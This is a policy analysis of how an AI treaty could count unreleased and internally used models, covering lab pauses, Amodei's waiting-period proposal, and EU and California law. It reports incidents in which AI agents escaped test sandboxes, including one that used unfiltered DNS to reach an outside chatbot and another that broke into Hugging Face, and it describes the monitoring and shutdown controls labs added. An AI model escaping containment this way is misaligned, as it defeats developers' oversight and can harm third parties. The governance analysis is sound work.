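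Developers sometimes withhold a model because they are worried about it. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Delaying a release does not by itself stop a company's own staff from using the model. A limit on released models could therefore leave out those that developers considered too dangerous to release.

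Internal use carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company first tried internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows each task from start to finish.

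### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for training and testing. The agent was working on a search task and could not reach a search engine directly. It then found that the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used DNS to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents.

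OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Beaumont, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This was its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The earlier one, in August, also followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

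The September pause also covered inference in which the models used tools, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for other companies kept running. An inspector counting released models would have recorded the same number before, during and after the pause, even though OpenAI had shut down the work it was worried about. A definition based on staff use would not have covered the model either, because the model was running as part of its own training.

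OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it keeps the model in a sandbox. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors its use closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers. The company requires one review before internal deployment and another before external deployment.

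Training has since resumed without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

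A treaty needs a date on which a new model begins to count, and the stages could provide one. New START used visible events, such as a missile leaving the factory. When a model moves from research to staff use, the weights can stay on the same machines, and the only change may be in who has permission to send it requests. Inspectors would have to rely on the company's review records, and OpenAI could change its review process at any time unless an agreement prevented that.

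OpenAI has also moved its safety requirements to earlier in a model's life. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards before deployment for models that reached the "High" level of dangerous capability. It required them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", only for models that reached the "Critical" level. By late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Given this concern about models still in training, OpenAI would presumably find it odd if a treaty counted models only at release.

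### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has proposed a rule about internal use that would apply whether or not a model is released. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

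Self-improvement comes in degrees. Anthropic and its competitors have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips. Amodei considers that unremarkable, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period is an attempt to separate the two without banning every use of AI in research.

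Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Simple arithmetic gives some support to the comparison. Suppose a new model would let researchers work s times as fast as they do with the old one. If they have to keep using the old model for W days, they lose about

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If a new model speeds up research by 20%, a 60-day wait to use it sets research back by 60 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 10 days. If the model doubles the speed, the wait sets research back by 30 days. The wait therefore slows research more when models are improving faster, which is when Amodei would most want it slowed.

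The same arithmetic explains the main objection, that the wait gains too little time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the rule would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another. Both are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide.

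Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The two articles' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used forecasts from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. He warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

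*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a wait of only 14 days for now, as an experiment, though the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and research would continue with the older models throughout.

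Critics also disagree about the risks of a longer wait. Lifland wants a slowdown lasting many years, which he thinks would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, often criticizes Amodei but agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That lead is probably long enough for a wait of two or three months, but it is too short for one of several years.

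OpenAI's two pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents, but they suggest that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa went too far when he told Scientific American earlier in 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

### Checking that nobody used the model

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save throughout training. Developers could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after they file a hash of its weights with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Filing the hash gives the wait a start date that the developer cannot backdate.

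The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The proposal lets a developer keep training a checkpoint during the wait. The reasoning is that a ban on further training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let improvements in training methods pile up and then take effect all at once. The exception is sensible but large, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference that a model still in training can be running on thousands of accelerators. OpenAI's model was in training when it reached the chatbot in September, so this rule would have allowed the run.

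A hash also proves only that certain weights existed on a certain date, not that nobody used them the following week. To check that, an auditor would need the logs and other monitoring methods that inspectors might use for any served model, plus some way to tell what each request was for. An agent that fixes a bug in a data-processing program may be doing ordinary maintenance or helping to train the next model, and often both.

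Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else has access to it, which is almost the reverse of a secret internal stage. Howard does not favour slowing down and offered the idea as a challenge to people who do. He argued that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. However, a competitor could use the top model to build a better one and take first place. Howard's rule does address the problem of a company using a strong private model to pull further ahead, which release-based limits would make worse.

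### How European and Californian law treat unreleased models

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly applies to AI only after release. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point.

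An explanatory passage in the Act deals with internal use more directly. A model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a product the developer sells. It does not count if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a product might or might not count under that wording.

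Two incidents in summer 2026 are testing the research exclusion. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when its models escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the agents to target it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes, which 北京商报 attributes to badly configured network isolation at an outside testing partner. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

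The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has officially confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

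The Commission could argue that the incidents showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research, since both incidents happened during testing, before any release that would trigger the Act's duties. The Act's exemption does not cover real-world testing, but this may not help the Commission much, because the companies had meant to keep the tests in a simulated environment. The Commission may have a better argument about models already on sale. Developers of the most capable released models must assess risks from the models' development as well as their use, and the Commission could ask whether those assessments covered the companies' own tests.

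California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines the two approaches. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. But the law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. They must review those risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

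SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also mentions storing a model, but the law does not limit any of these activities, and the state cannot learn from a summary of risks how many copies are running. Amodei's proposals would go further by requiring companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release.

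### One unreleased model under two definitions

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents on an unreleased model, writing code and doing AI research day and night. The agents work as many hours as 84,000 full-time employees. If the model is about as efficient to serve as Mistral's Large 4 was assumed to be, at 57.5 agents per accelerator, it needs about 350 GB300 accelerators. At four accelerators per copy, that is 87 loaded copies.

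A definition based on release counts none of this internal use, while one based on running the model counts all of it, in whichever unit the parties have chosen. The table compares the two definitions for this model and some variations.

| Situation | Counted if "deployed" means released | Counted if "deployed" means running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on a disk | No | No |
| Model running only in its own training | No | Yes, unless the parties exempt training |
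| 20,000 internal agents | No | Yes |
| Outside experts testing the model | Depends on the wording | Yes, unless the parties exempt testing |
| Model on sale to customers | Yes | Yes |
| Weights online for anyone to download | Yes | Only on machines that inspectors know about |

The release-based definition has the advantage of being easy to check. An inspector can open an account, read the price list and see which models are available, without learning any secrets. The definition also covers a model like Large 4 as soon as its developer puts the weights online, when no running-based count could include all the copies.

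A limit that counts only released models would give a company at its limit a reason to keep its next model private and use it for AI research. To the public, progress would seem to have stopped while the company's internal models kept improving. This may be acceptable if the limit is meant to control misuse by customers, but a limit meant to slow self-improvement would fail almost completely, because that research happens before release.

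The definition based on whether a model is running is closer to New START's, which counted a missile in a working launcher whether or not anyone outside the military had access to it. It includes the 20,000 internal agents, but a general limit high enough to allow the million-agent commercial service would hardly restrain them, because they need only 2% of the 17,400 accelerators that service needed. Parties worried about self-improvement would need a separate, much lower limit on computing for AI research, which is close to what Lifland prefers.

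An AI agreement would also have to settle how to treat tests. Following New START's exception for test launchers, it might exempt a declared test site with, for example, 500 accelerators. That site could hold 28,750 agents, more than the whole example, even though 500 is a small fraction of 17,400. The exemption would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need to confirm that the site was only running tests. Tests left out of the count should still have to follow safety rules, since the break-in at Hugging Face began as a test.

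The greatest difficulty with a definition based on whether a model is running is that inspectors would have to visit research clusters as well as the clusters that serve customers. Developers keep their newest models and methods on research clusters, and checking those models by re-running answers would require weights that nobody outside the company has ever had.

Companies have begun to let outsiders in on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out terms for four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the access employees have. These arrangements involve assessors the company has accepted. Giving the same access to a rival government's inspectors would be much harder, and the company's own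 government might forbid it.
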